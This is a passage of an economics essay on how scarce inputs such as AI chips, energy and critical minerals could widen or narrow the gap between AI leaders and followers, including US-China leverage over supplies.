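A scarce input narrows the gap between leader and follower if each has its own fixed supply. A country that keeps adding robots to the same land gets less from each extra robot. This makes p negative, so shares gradually even out, as they do for parabolic replicators.

If the two sides buy the input in the same market, the larger one may get most of it. In Epoch AI's estimate, doubling a developer's computing power quadruples its output, so a developer with 60 chips gains 1.5 times as much from one more chip as a developer with 40. The larger developer could outbid the smaller one at auction and still keep about a third of what the chip is worth to it, so a shortage of chips would increase its lead.

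Energy owners could also end up with most of the gains. If they start with 5% of income and the elasticity of substitution between machines and energy is 0.5, a tenfold increase in machines with no growth in the energy supply raises their share to 34%. A 100-fold increase raises it to 84%, and someone who owned 99% of the machines would then receive less than 16% of all income. If machines could replace energy more easily, with an elasticity of 1, the energy owners' share would stay at 5%.

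Investors so far expect gains for only a few suppliers. The IEA found that the share prices of companies making gas turbines and electrical equipment, and of some nuclear companies and energy startups, had become more closely linked to AI. AI's energy demand was too small to raise share prices across the energy sector.

A country that falls behind in AI can still be in a strong position if it controls an input that the leader can't replace. Some equipment in AI data centres depends on materials from a few producers, notably China, and governments have already restricted trade in critical minerals and batteries. China could withhold its supplies to slow an American leader, or trade them for technology. The United States has similar leverage over China through its controls on AI chips. Either country's advantage lasts only until the other finds a substitute, and better AI could help it find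 one sooner.
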